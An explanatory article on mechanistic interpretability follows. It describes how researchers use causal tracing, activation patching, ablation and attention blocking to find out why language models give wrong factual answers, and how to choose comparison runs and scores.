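# Using attribution patching and activation interventions to find out why a language model gave a wrong factual answer

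## How a model answers a factual question, and three reasons it may answer wrongly

Large language models sometimes state false facts fluently and confidently. Researchers call these errors factual hallucinations, and they look much alike in the output even when their causes differ. A model that gives the wrong birthplace for someone may have stored nothing about that person, or it may have stored the right city and still produced a different one. Anyone with access to the model's weights can investigate by recording the numbers the model computes on its way to an answer, overwriting some of them, letting the rest of the computation run, and checking whether the answer changes. These experiments are called activation interventions. There are many thousands of places to intervene in a model, so experimenters often begin with attribution patching, which uses gradients (the same derivatives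 used in training) to estimate the effect of every such change at once. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computation produces its behavior.

An intervention is hard to interpret unless we know roughly how a model computes a correct answer, so it helps to start with a model that gets the answer right.

### From prompt to answer

The prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of" is about a fact with a subject (Barack Obama), a relation (place of birth) and an object (Honolulu). Given this prompt, the model only predicts the text that comes next.

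A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually get a token each, while a rarer name such as "Pietro Mennea" can come out as Piet, ro, Men and nea. The model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token, and a stack of layers then adds to that vector step by step. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. In the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, the vector for token $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

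$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is what the layer's attention heads add and $m$ is what its MLP adds. (The formula leaves out some normalization.) Because everything is a sum, an experimenter can replace one term and leave the others alone.

An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, reads from those positions in proportion to their weights, and adds the result to the current position. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a head as two units, one that determines which positions the head reads from and one that determines what information it takes from them. An MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) layer works on a single position and can't read from the others. So information about Obama can reach the word "of", where the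 model makes its prediction, only through an attention head.

MLP layers look more like a memory. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with a unit that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and a single large weight that connects it to "in San Francisco". This example is simplified, because one unit in a real network often responds to several unrelated concepts.

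After the last layer the model compares the final vector at "of" with one stored vector per vocabulary token. Each comparison is a dot product, and its result is that token's logit, a raw score that can be any number. The softmax function turns logits $z$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}} \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = z_a - z_b$$

The right-hand formula is the useful one for diagnosis. For example, if Chicago has a logit of 17 and Honolulu has a logit of 15, Chicago is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as Honolulu, regardless of the other tokens' logits. If the model always outputs its top token, a wrong answer means that some other token had a higher logit than the first token of the right answer.

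### The three-step account of factual recall

Geva and colleagues studied two openly available models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). Their main method was to block attention from the last position to chosen earlier positions, over a window of layers, and measure how far the probability of the answer fell. They concluded that the models answer a factual question in three steps.

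The first step is enrichment. While the model processes the name, its early and middle layers add stored attributes to the residual stream at the last subject token, here "Obama". To measure this, the researchers translated the vector at that position into vocabulary tokens and counted how many of the top 50 were words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. For Iron Man, the list included Marvel, Avenger, armor and Stark. Zeroing out early MLP layers cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers cut it by less than 30%. In the Obama prompt, enrichment can't depend on the question, because the question's wording comes after the name and attention can't reach later tokens.

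Next, information about the relation reaches the last position. Blocking the last position's attention to the non-subject tokens lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%, and this effect occurred at earlier layers than the effect of blocking attention to the subject. The last position therefore represents something like "place of birth" before it receives much information about Obama.

Finally, attention heads in the upper layers extract the requested attribute from the enriched subject vector. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the output of at least one attention layer, translated into vocabulary tokens, ranked the model's final answer first. The same answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject vector that the heads read from. So the heads were selecting one attribute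 from many, rather than copying the top-ranked one.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, divide the steps slightly differently. In their account, early layers enrich the subject, attention in the middle layers carries the subject information to the last token, and upper layers then extract the attribute. The difference matters a little when looking for a fault. If carrying and selecting are one operation, a wrong attribute at the last token points to the attention heads that carried it there, but if they are separate, the right attribute could reach the last token and still not be selected at a later layer.

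Recalling which sport an athlete plays is a narrower case that fits the general picture well. Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied 1,500 athletes whose sport Pythia 2.8B, another small open model, could name. The model looked up the sport mostly in MLP layers 2 to 6, and the team could read the sport from its activations even when the input was only the athlete's name. To answer the question, a few attention heads then extracted the sport. When the team replaced this extraction step with a simple classifier built from the weights of one head, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%.

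The evidence for this account comes from short cloze prompts, which are fill-in-the-blank sentences where the object is the next token. Both teams also kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, so applying the account to errors is an extrapolation. The account may not hold for every model family either. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found that early MLP layers played the expected role in GPT and LLaMA models, but that early attention contributed more in Qwen-based models.

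A model can answer correctly without recalling the fact. Given "Astrid Lindgren was born in", it can answer "Sweden" because it has stored the fact or because the name sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) separated these cases in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*. They found that exact recall depended on mid-range MLP layers, as earlier work had reported, whereas heuristics and guesses depended on late MLP layers at the last token. The three-step account is a reasonable default hypothesis when investigating an error, but it needs checking on the model being studied.

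### Three suspected causes of a wrong answer

If recall works roughly like this, it can break in more than one place.

A model may answer wrongly because the subject is unfamiliar. Cheang and colleagues give the example "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", which a model might complete with "Portland". The training text contained little or nothing about this person, so enrichment adds little. The rest of the prompt still indicates that a city should come next, so the model produces one, and the result reads as well as a true sentence.

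The subject may also be familiar and the right attribute present, but the attention heads fail to select it. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about who makes the Bluesmobile, the car from the film *The Blues Brothers*. A model may be able to retrieve "Dodge" and still answer "The Blues Brothers". In their account, the signal for the task (name the producer) is too weak, so the model answers by free association with the car's name.

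Errors of this general kind seem to be common. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested Llama, Qwen and Mistral models and could decode the first token of the right answer from the middle layers in a substantial fraction of failures. They also found that activations from a phrasing of a question that succeeded could help one that failed, more consistently through late MLP outputs than through late attention. So finding that an answer is present but not selected isn't enough to show that the attention heads in particular are at fault.

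The third possible reason is co-occurrence. A model asked where Barack Obama was born may answer "Chicago" because Obama and Chicago often appear together in its training text. The same association gives a correct answer to "Barack Obama worked in the city of", so every component may be working as it does when the model answers correctly.

The first reason, that the subject is unfamiliar, concerns the input and how it compares with what the model has seen before. The second, that the heads failed to select the right answer, concerns a component of the model. The third, that the wrong answer is a learned co-occurrence, concerns the training data. Two or all three can apply to the same error.

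These reasons can overlap, as in the Chicago error. The training text would explain why Chicago was a strong candidate, and particular heads may also have extracted Chicago instead of the correct answer, Honolulu. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern across three models in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*. Among errors where the right answer appeared in the MLP outputs but later lost to a wrong one, the subject's association with the wrong answer averaged 1.69, against 1.17 for the right one. Their measure compares the input vectors of the two words, so it is only a rough stand-in for how often the words appear together in training text.

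A model can also apply a learned co-occurrence to an unfamiliar subject. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) trained models on data in which a surname predicted an attribute with adjustable strength, then asked them about people absent from the data. When the correlation was strong, the models tended to give these people the attribute associated with their surname. The answer "Portland" for Brenda Johnston could have a similar source.

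The hardest causes to tell apart are an unfamiliar subject and a failed selection. When Geva and colleagues fed the attention layers an early, barely enriched version of the subject, extraction fell by up to half, so even attention heads that work properly will fail if enrichment has already failed. Yu and colleagues likewise found that attention failed to favour the right object in both of their classes of error, enrichment hallucinations and extraction hallucinations.

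A fact's rarity is also a poor guide to whether a model has stored it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% without step-by-step thinking. Encoding rates for popular and rare facts differed by a few percentage points, while recall rates often differed by more than 25 points. This behavioural evidence doesn't show which heads or layers are responsible, but it means that a large model may well have stored the answer to a question about an obscure subject.

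For these reasons, it makes more sense to test each claim separately than to sort errors into three categories. The divisions used in the published experiments also do not exactly match the three causes. Yu and colleagues divide errors by whether the right object surfaced early on, and Cheang and colleagues by whether the answer depended on the subject (associated versus unassociated hallucinations).

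### Stored knowledge, copied text and "retrieval heads"

All three causes concern answers from stored knowledge, where the prompt asks for the object but does not contain it. When a model instead misreports a document in its prompt, Yu and colleagues call the output unfaithful rather than non-factual. These errors depend on different mechanisms.

The term "retrieval head" can obscure this distinction because it has two meanings. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, use it for heads that copy from the prompt. They hid a sentence in a long unrelated text and asked the model about it. They then scored each head by how often the token it attended to most was in the hidden sentence and matched the token the model produced. Fewer than 5% of heads qualified as retrieval heads. In one test, the hidden sentence said the best thing to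 do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. When they masked the retrieval heads, the model named the Golden Gate Bridge instead. But masking the same heads made little difference when a model answered benchmark questions directly, without writing out its reasoning.

Yang and colleagues use the same term for heads that extract a stored attribute of a subject, such as "Tokyo" for "Japan". The names *context retrieval head*, for heads that copy, and *extraction head*, for heads that draw on stored knowledge, distinguish the two kinds. Someone trying to explain why a model said Obama was born in Chicago might switch off the retrieval heads listed in the long-context literature. This would probably change very little, and they could wrongly conclude that attention played no part in the error.

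## Corrupting and restoring activations to measure an indirect effect

Switching off a whole group of heads is an imprecise test because each head may be doing several things at once. Activation patching is more controlled. An experimenter runs the model on two inputs, copies one component's output from the first run into the second, and measures how much the answer changes. A component is any part of the model that the experimenter can overwrite separately, usually an attention head or an MLP layer at one token position. The reasoning behind patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for working out how an intervention produces its effect.

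In the standard example of an indirect effect, a drug acts on a disease directly but also gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The part of the drug's effect that passes through the aspirin is its indirect effect, and the aspirin is the mediator.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, with neurons and attention heads in the role of the aspirin. Given "The nurse said that", a model assigned "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. To measure how much of this change passed through a particular neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it had taken for "man".

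An experimenter can rerun the same model on the same prompt and change one thing at a time, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

### The three runs

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, turned this idea into a procedure for factual recall, which they called causal tracing. It takes three runs. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", they go as follows:

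1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle". The experimenter saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses information about the subject, and "Seattle" becomes much less likely. (Other experiments replace the subject with a different one, which can give different results.)
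3. In the corrupted run with restoration, the experimenter repeats the corrupted run but overwrites one activation with its saved value from the clean run. All later computation continues from there, without further interference.

The clean run, or reference run, supplies the activations to insert. When a model gets a fact wrong, there is no correct run on that prompt to copy activations from, so the experimenter has to find a substitute.

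Let $S$ be the answer score, the number by which the experimenter judges the result. A good default is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. The total effect (TE) of the corruption, and the indirect effect (IE) of a component $c$, are

$$\text{TE} = S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{corrupted}} \qquad\qquad \text{IE}_c = S_{\text{restored}(c)} - S_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Averaging over $N$ prompts gives the average indirect effect:

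$$\text{AIE}_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{IE}_c^{(n)}$$

In an invented example, the logit of Honolulu is 4 higher than the logit of Chicago in the clean run, so the score is +4. Corrupting the subject lowers the score to −2, which makes Chicago the more probable answer. Restoring one MLP layer's output raises it to +1. The total effect is 4 − (−2) = 6, and the indirect effect of that MLP layer is 1 − (−2) = 3, so the recovered share is 3/6, or one half. With that output restored, Honolulu is again more probable than Chicago, by a factor of $e^1$, or about 2.7, compared with $e^4$, or about 55, in the clean run.

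The recovered share makes different prompts and models easier to compare. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) scales logit differences this way, with 0 meaning no recovery and 1 meaning full recovery. But the share becomes unreliable when the corruption barely changes the answer, because dividing by a total effect close to zero makes small fluctuations look like large recoveries.

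The shares also can't be added together as parts of a whole. Suppose restoring the residual stream at "Obama" after layer 15 recovers half of the total effect, and restoring it after layer 16 also recovers half. The residual stream is a running total, so the two vectors probably carry much of the same information, and restoring both may recover little more than restoring either one. Restoring the last layer's vector at the last token always recovers the whole effect, because the model computes its prediction from that vector.

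### What causal tracing found

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer model that Geva and colleagues later studied, answered correctly. Their noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for its input tokens. They used the probability of the right answer as the score, which averaged 27.0% in the clean runs and about 8.5% in the corrupted runs, for an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

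Restoring a single residual stream vector had a large effect at two sites. The late site, at the prompt's final token in the upper layers, was expected because the model makes its prediction there. The new finding was the early site, in the middle layers at the subject's last token, such as "Needle". The average indirect effect there peaked at 8.7 points at layer 15, nearly half of the total effect.

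Meng and colleagues then restored MLP and attention outputs separately. They restored ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring one layer's MLP or attention output generally had almost no effect. At the early site, the MLP outputs had an average indirect effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. At the late site, attention mattered more.

A further experiment tested whether the MLP layers were responsible for the effect at the early site. The researchers restored a vector at the subject's last token, but held the MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. Restoring a low layer now had little effect, while restoring a higher layer worked about as well as before. So clean information in the low layers helped only if the MLP layers above could process it. When the researchers held the attention outputs to their corrupted values instead, they saw no such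 contrast. This fits the enrichment step in Geva and colleagues' account of recall.

Results vary a lot between facts, which the averages don't show. For "Windows Media Player", restoring activations at "Windows" recovered the manufacturer, and the name's last token was not decisive. The model's answer for the location of Mitsubishi Electric likewise depended on "Mitsubishi" rather than "Electric". Anyone diagnosing a single error should therefore trace every token of the subject, not just the last.

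In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) found the same two sites in newer models. They traced facts in Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and two diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. All four had an early site, mainly in the MLP layers, and a late site where attention dominated. Among the third of facts that each model was most confident about, restoring the early site recovered up to 86% of the lost probability in Llama and 77% in Qwen. In the diffusion models it recovered only 31% and 53%, and recall was spread over more layers and positions. Early attention also contributed less in Qwen, which is consistent with what Choe and colleagues found in Qwen-based models.

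Results can depend on whether the prompt is written or spoken, as well as on the model. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (Modica, Landin and colleagues, 2026) tested SpiritLM, a model that accepts both text and speech, on the same kind of factual prompts as text and as synthesized speech. The pattern familiar from written prompts was much weaker and more diffuse for spoken ones, even though the researchers kept only spoken prompts that the model could answer.

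Like the three-step account, all of this evidence comes from correct answers, so the sites in a failed run might be different.

### Restoring and corrupting test different things

Causal tracing copies clean activations into a corrupted run. An experimenter can also copy corrupted activations into a clean run to see which ones break the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the first direction denoising and the second noising. Denoising tests whether a component's clean output is sufficient to restore the right answer, while noising tests whether it is necessary to keep it.

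These two methods can give opposite results, even though they seem to measure the same thing. For example, two components, A and B, might both carry correct information in the clean run and incorrect information in the corrupted run.

Suppose first that the model needs both. Perhaps A brings information about Obama to the last token, B brings "place of birth", and a later layer combines them to produce Honolulu. Restoring only one of them in the corrupted run doesn't recover the answer, because the other is still wrong. But corrupting either one in the clean run destroys the answer.

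Now suppose either A or B is enough, for example because they are two heads that can each bring Honolulu to the last token. Restoring A alone recovers the answer, but corrupting A alone has no effect because B still supplies it.

| How the answer depends on A and B | Restore only A in the corrupted run | Corrupt only A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | Answer stays wrong | Answer becomes wrong |
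| A OR B | Answer becomes right | Answer stays right |

In both cases A helps produce the answer, but one of the two experiments misses it. A null result in one direction is therefore weak evidence that a component doesn't matter. Patching A and B together would settle both cases, but a real model has far too many pairs to test them all. Real components also rarely behave as cleanly as logic gates. Each one usually moves the score part of the way, and when an experimenter disables one head, others may partly compensate.

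Restoration results can also be misread. Suppose a later component, C, reads from A and B and produces the answer. Restoring C alone is sufficient even in the AND case, because C's saved output was computed from clean versions of A and B. A successful restoration therefore shows that the right output from C is enough, given everything else in the corrupted run. It doesn't show that C computes the answer by itself or that the fault began there.

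*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says strong evidence requires that patching restores the behaviour, ablation (removing the component's output) destroys it, and the effect carries over to new examples. Terminology varies between papers, so it's worth checking which way the activations were copied. For example, a figure caption in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) uses "sufficient" and "necessary" the other way round from Heimersheim and Nanda.

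### Kinds of intervention

The simplest choice is to patch one component at a time, though how specific the result is depends on the size of the component. Restoring the residual stream at one position restores everything earlier layers wrote there, while restoring a single head's output restores only that head's contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with large components and moving to smaller ones. The most fine-grained method they describe, path patching, lets a patched value reach only one chosen later component. This can show whether a head affects the answer directly or through another head.

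Restoring a large component can have an effect that no single part of it explains. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, tested this on mixture-of-experts models, which replace each large MLP with many smaller networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring one layer's combined expert output at the last token raised the logit difference by 0.90, and a single expert accounted for about half of that. In Mixtral 8x7B, restoring the expert they had singled out worked less well than restoring the other active expert in its layer. Restoring the pair of experts that the model had selected worked better on average than restoring other pairs, so the effect came from the pair together.

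Patching a window of neighbouring layers can reveal effects too small to see in any one layer, but it can also exaggerate them. Meng and colleagues used windows of ten layers to detect such small effects. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda compared the peak effect of patching a window with the sum of the effects of patching its layers one by one. The window's peak was 1.40 times the sum for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. They suggest that the layers may do something together that none does alone, or that patching them all may stop corrupted information from re-entering between them. Either way, the result describes the whole window and can't be attributed to its middle layer. Zhang and Nanda advise trying single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small.

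An experimenter can also replace a component's output without copying anything from a second prompt. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, and mean ablation with its average over a dataset. Both are usually applied to a clean run to test whether the component is necessary for the model's answer. But they remove everything the component was contributing. If a head's output reflects both that a sentence is in English and that its subject is the Colosseum, zeroing the output removes both. Patching in the output from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and keeps the information about the language.

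A second objection is that zeros and averages may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites this as a reason for using activations from another real input. Ablation is still useful as a cross-check. When Park and Jo zeroed windows of MLP layers at the subject's last token in the two diffusion models, the most damaging windows largely matched the layers that causal tracing had identified, with rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.98.

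Attention blocking leaves a component's output in place and cuts a route between two token positions. A head's weights are the softmax of one raw score per position. Geva and colleagues set the score for a chosen position to minus infinity in every head of a layer, which makes its weight exactly zero:

$$M_{rc}^{\ell+1,j} = -\infty \quad \text{for every head } j$$

Here $M$ is added to the raw scores before the softmax so that position $r$ can no longer read from position $c$. Causal tracing is used to find where information is located, and blocking to find when it moves. If blocking the route from "Obama" to the last token in some layers doesn't change the wrong answer "Chicago", the answer probably didn't depend on what that route carried in those layers.

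This conclusion is limited because information about Obama could still reach the last token through a word in between, such as "born", or through a layer outside the blocked window. The remaining attention weights also grow so that they still add up to one. The heads therefore read more from the other positions, which may cause some of the change in the answer.

Each intervention needs its own run of the model, as Zhang and colleagues point out. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head separately at every position of a ten-token prompt would take 12,000 runs for a single fact. Attribution patching avoids most of these runs.

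## Choosing the comparison run and the score when the model's answer is wrong

If the model answers that Obama was born in Chicago, causal tracing has no correct run to copy activations from, so they have to come from somewhere else.

The choice of source matters because patching only finds components that process what differs between two runs. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can reveal components that handle Merkel or Biden, but not the ones that make the model answer with a country, because those are equally necessary in both runs. We therefore learn something different about the error from each substitute for the missing run.

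| Source of the comparison | What a positive result suggests | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on the subject that makes the model prefer the truth | The original activation favoured the wrong answer | No noise draw reverses the preference |
| A rewording the model answers correctly | The fact is stored, and this activation differs when recall works | Every rewording gives a wrong answer |
| A correct sample from the same prompt | The model can still change course after its first token | All samples are wrong, or the error lies in the first token |
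| The same relation with a well-known subject | Later layers can use a correctly computed attribute | No comparable subject exists |
| Blocking or ablation, with no reference run | The wrong answer depended on what was removed | The experimenter needs to know what a correct computation would look like |

### Noise and rewordings

Yu and colleagues added random noise to the subject and kept the draws meant to make the model prefer the true answer. Noise removes information about Obama, so it can't supply his birthplace. If Honolulu overtakes Chicago in a noisy run, the noise may have lowered Chicago's score more than Honolulu's. Copying a noisy activation into the failed run can show that the original activation favoured Chicago, but not that the noisy one contains the fact. The method also selects for errors in which the two answers were already close, because noise reverses those most easily,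 and with enough draws one may succeed by luck.

If the model answers a reworded version of the question correctly, that run is a more natural comparison. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested how often this happens with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on trivia questions. They asked each question in up to 30 equivalent ways and also varied the instructions and the decoding settings, which control how the model picks its tokens. If any variant produced the right answer, they called the error a semantic illusion. If none did, and the model never expressed uncertainty, they called it a confabulation. With ten paraphrases, 62% of errors were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations.

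The 62% slightly overstates how often a paraphrase can serve as a reference, because it includes errors that only a new instruction or decoding setting corrected. The 36% is an upper bound on the share of errors where the knowledge is inaccessible, since testing more variants can only move errors out of that group. Labels based on about ten paraphrases agreed well with labels based on all 30. But even among reword-dependent errors, Gemma answered the median question correctly on only 17% of its paraphrases, and Llama on 13%. If each paraphrase had an independent 13% chance of working, ten would include at least one correct run about three times in four, and 30 would almost always include one.

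A single success among 30 attempts could also be a guess. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) uses a stricter standard, counting a model as knowing a fact only if the model answers the original question correctly across repeated generations. It then looks for slight changes to the prompt that produce a wrong answer. The model gives some of these wrong answers with high certainty, so a confident error doesn't rule out finding a good reference run.

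If a patch from a reliable paraphrase restores the right answer, this is evidence that the model has stored the fact and that the patched activation is part of what differs when recall succeeds. It is also evidence against an unfamiliar subject being the cause. These conclusions may not apply to persistent errors, though. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) found that asking for entirely factual answers helped much more with errors the model made despite knowing the fact than with errors it made without knowing it. A study that uses only paraphrases for comparison mainly examines errors made despite knowledge.

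Paraphrases also create a practical problem because their words don't line up. The last tokens of two prompts correspond reasonably well, but a word in the middle of one may have no counterpart in the other. Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *Can you map it to English?*, where they used translations as rewordings. They took reading and common-sense questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language, and put them in the same multiple-choice format. They then copied the English activation at the last or second-to-last token into the failed run, one layer at a time.

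This patch corrected more answers than a control patch from an unrelated English question with the same correct letter. The control is needed because a patch could succeed just by transferring the answer letter. In factual recall, the equivalent control is an activation from a prompt about an unrelated subject with the same answer. Another check, used in *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026), is to copy a run's own activations back into it and confirm that nothing changes.

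Translating the question can also supply a comparison run for some factual errors. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) reports that in 21.7% of the multilingual recall errors it examined, the model could answer correctly in English but answered wrongly in the language of the question.

If every rewording of the question fails, the passage where the fact probably first appeared in the model's training data may still work as the prompt for the comparison run. Calderon and colleagues used such passages to test whether a fact was encoded. But a run on this passage differs from the failed run in many ways unrelated to the error. Another option is step-by-step thinking, which recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly. However, the reasoning text may state the answer before the model gives it. Patching from the final step could then identify context retrieval heads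 that copy the answer from that text instead of the heads that recall the fact.

### Correct and incorrect samples from one prompt

Models usually pick each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. These two runs can be compared without any difference in wording. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, patched activations between such runs in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model with 28 layers.

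The model completed each of 61 prompts 20 times. For 27 of the prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were hallucinated. Only four of these 27 were plain factual questions. One asked for the capital of Myanmar, and the model sometimes answered Naypyidaw and sometimes Yangon. Most of the other 23 contained a false premise or a made-up person or theory.

Akarlar then used eight of the 27 prompts for patching. After the model generated its first token in a hallucinated run, he replaced the residual stream at that token in one layer with the vector from a correct run, and let the model continue. He ran 24 trials per layer. At the best layer, 33.3% of the hallucinated runs became correct. Resampling the prompt without a patch gave a correct answer in 10.4% of 48 trials.

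Two controls tested whether any disturbance would work as well as the matched patch, which uses an activation from a correct run of the same prompt. Patching in an activation from a correct run of a different prompt succeeded in 12.5% of 48 trials, and patching in one from another hallucinated run of the same prompt succeeded in 12.5% of 24 trials. The matched patch differed from the unpatched baseline at p = 0.025, but from the different-prompt control only at p = 0.056. So the evidence that the activation has to come from the same prompt is borderline.

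The result is probably weaker than these p-values suggest. The 33.3% correction rate is the highest among 28 layers, and the p-values were not adjusted for testing that many. The average across layers was 16.0%. Akarlar also reports different correction rates across experiments for the same setting, layer 20 at the first step after the fork: 12.5%, 20.8%, 29.2% and 33.3%. The lowest is no better than the controls.

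Patching in the opposite direction, from a hallucinated run into a correct one, had a much larger effect. It turned up to 87.5% of correct runs into hallucinations, and 68.5% on average across layers. Akarlar concludes that hallucination is a state that a model enters easily but leaves with difficulty. A simpler possibility is that almost any disturbance might push a correct run towards a wrong answer, since ordinary resampling rarely gave a correct answer to these prompts. The controls covered only correction, so they don't measure how often an unrelated patch would have made a correct run hallucinate.

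The bigger limitation for diagnosing a factual error is that the two runs have identical activations until the model picks its first token, so there is nothing to patch before then. In the Myanmar example, the model has already begun to name a city by the time the runs differ. The experiment can show whether a model recovers from a bad start, but not why Yangon had a high logit.

For many questions a model gets wrong, repeated sampling never produces the correct answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models. For 56% of the questions, every answer was wrong. But for 9% of the questions, a classifier trained on the model's activations scored the right answer above all the wrong ones, even though the model had never produced it. A model may therefore encode a fact even when sampling never produces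 the correct answer.

### Borrowing another subject, or doing without a reference

A run about somebody else is much easier to find. A model that fails on Obama may correctly complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo", but patching from that run can only bring in Tupelo. To restore Honolulu, the experimenter needs a subject who was also born there, such as Bruno Mars.

Suppose a late activation from the Bruno Mars run makes the model answer "Honolulu" for Obama. The layers after the patch can evidently turn a good attribute into the right output. That doesn't show that the model had Honolulu available for Obama, since the patch may have supplied it. Early patches are even less informative. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) points out that patching early in the network, at the tokens where two prompts differ, comes close to replacing the input. At the token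 "Obama", such a patch mostly asks the model about Bruno Mars. (Patching from a known subject into a run on an unknown one is also a way to test for unfamiliarity.)

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, studied models that had learned contradictory facts. They trained the models on biographies of invented people, 1,000 of whom had two conflicting biographies, for example naming different universities. A reference run about another person with the same university brought in unrelated differences between the two people. So they trained a second, clean copy of each model on the biographies without the contradictions, and patched from the clean copy into the conflicted one on the same prompt.

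In GPT-2 XL, patching in activations from a prompt about another person at the best single attention layer changed the answer in 23.5% of cases, and patching in the clean copy's activations changed it in 21.4%. For conflicts about real facts, suitable other subjects were hard to find, so the experiment used only the clean copy. Patching in its activations at the layer that had worked best for the invented people changed 9.4% of those answers. Using a clean copy removes the mismatch between subjects but requires training a model without the suspected error, which nobody can do for most errors in a finished model.

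Blocking and ablation avoid these problems and apply to any error, even one the model makes every time. But they mostly show what the wrong answer depends on. If removing a head's output makes "Chicago" less likely, the head supported Chicago, but the experiment doesn't show what the head should have done instead.

Blocking can also underestimate how much a piece of information matters. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) compared blocking with patching on facts stated in the prompt, such as the name of a dog. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, patching at the name's position switched the answer completely, up to the late layers. Blocking the last token's attention to that position had a sizeable effect only in the last five layers, where it removed 59% of the benefit of having read the fact. The rest of the benefit reached the last token through other words. The model was copying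 these facts from the prompt, though, rather than recalling them. In Qwen3.5-2B, some layers compress all the earlier tokens into a single state, so those layers had no separate route between two tokens to block.

To find what produces the wrong answer, the experimenter can use the failed run itself as the reference. The experimenter corrupts the subject until the model no longer outputs Chicago, then puts the original activations back one at a time to see which restore that answer. This works for every error, but the experimenter must choose how to corrupt the subject.

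### Gaussian noise or a different subject

Zhang and Nanda compared token replacement with the Gaussian noise used in the original causal tracing experiments. Token replacement swaps the subject for a similar one with the same number of tokens, such as replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum.

They tested both noise and replacement on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, restoring the MLP outputs at the subject's last token. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16. With replacement, this peak was hardly visible, and across window sizes the peak under noise was two to five times higher. How much the middle MLP layers stand out in causal tracing thus depends partly on how the experimenter corrupts the run. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, replacement gave the more concentrated result.

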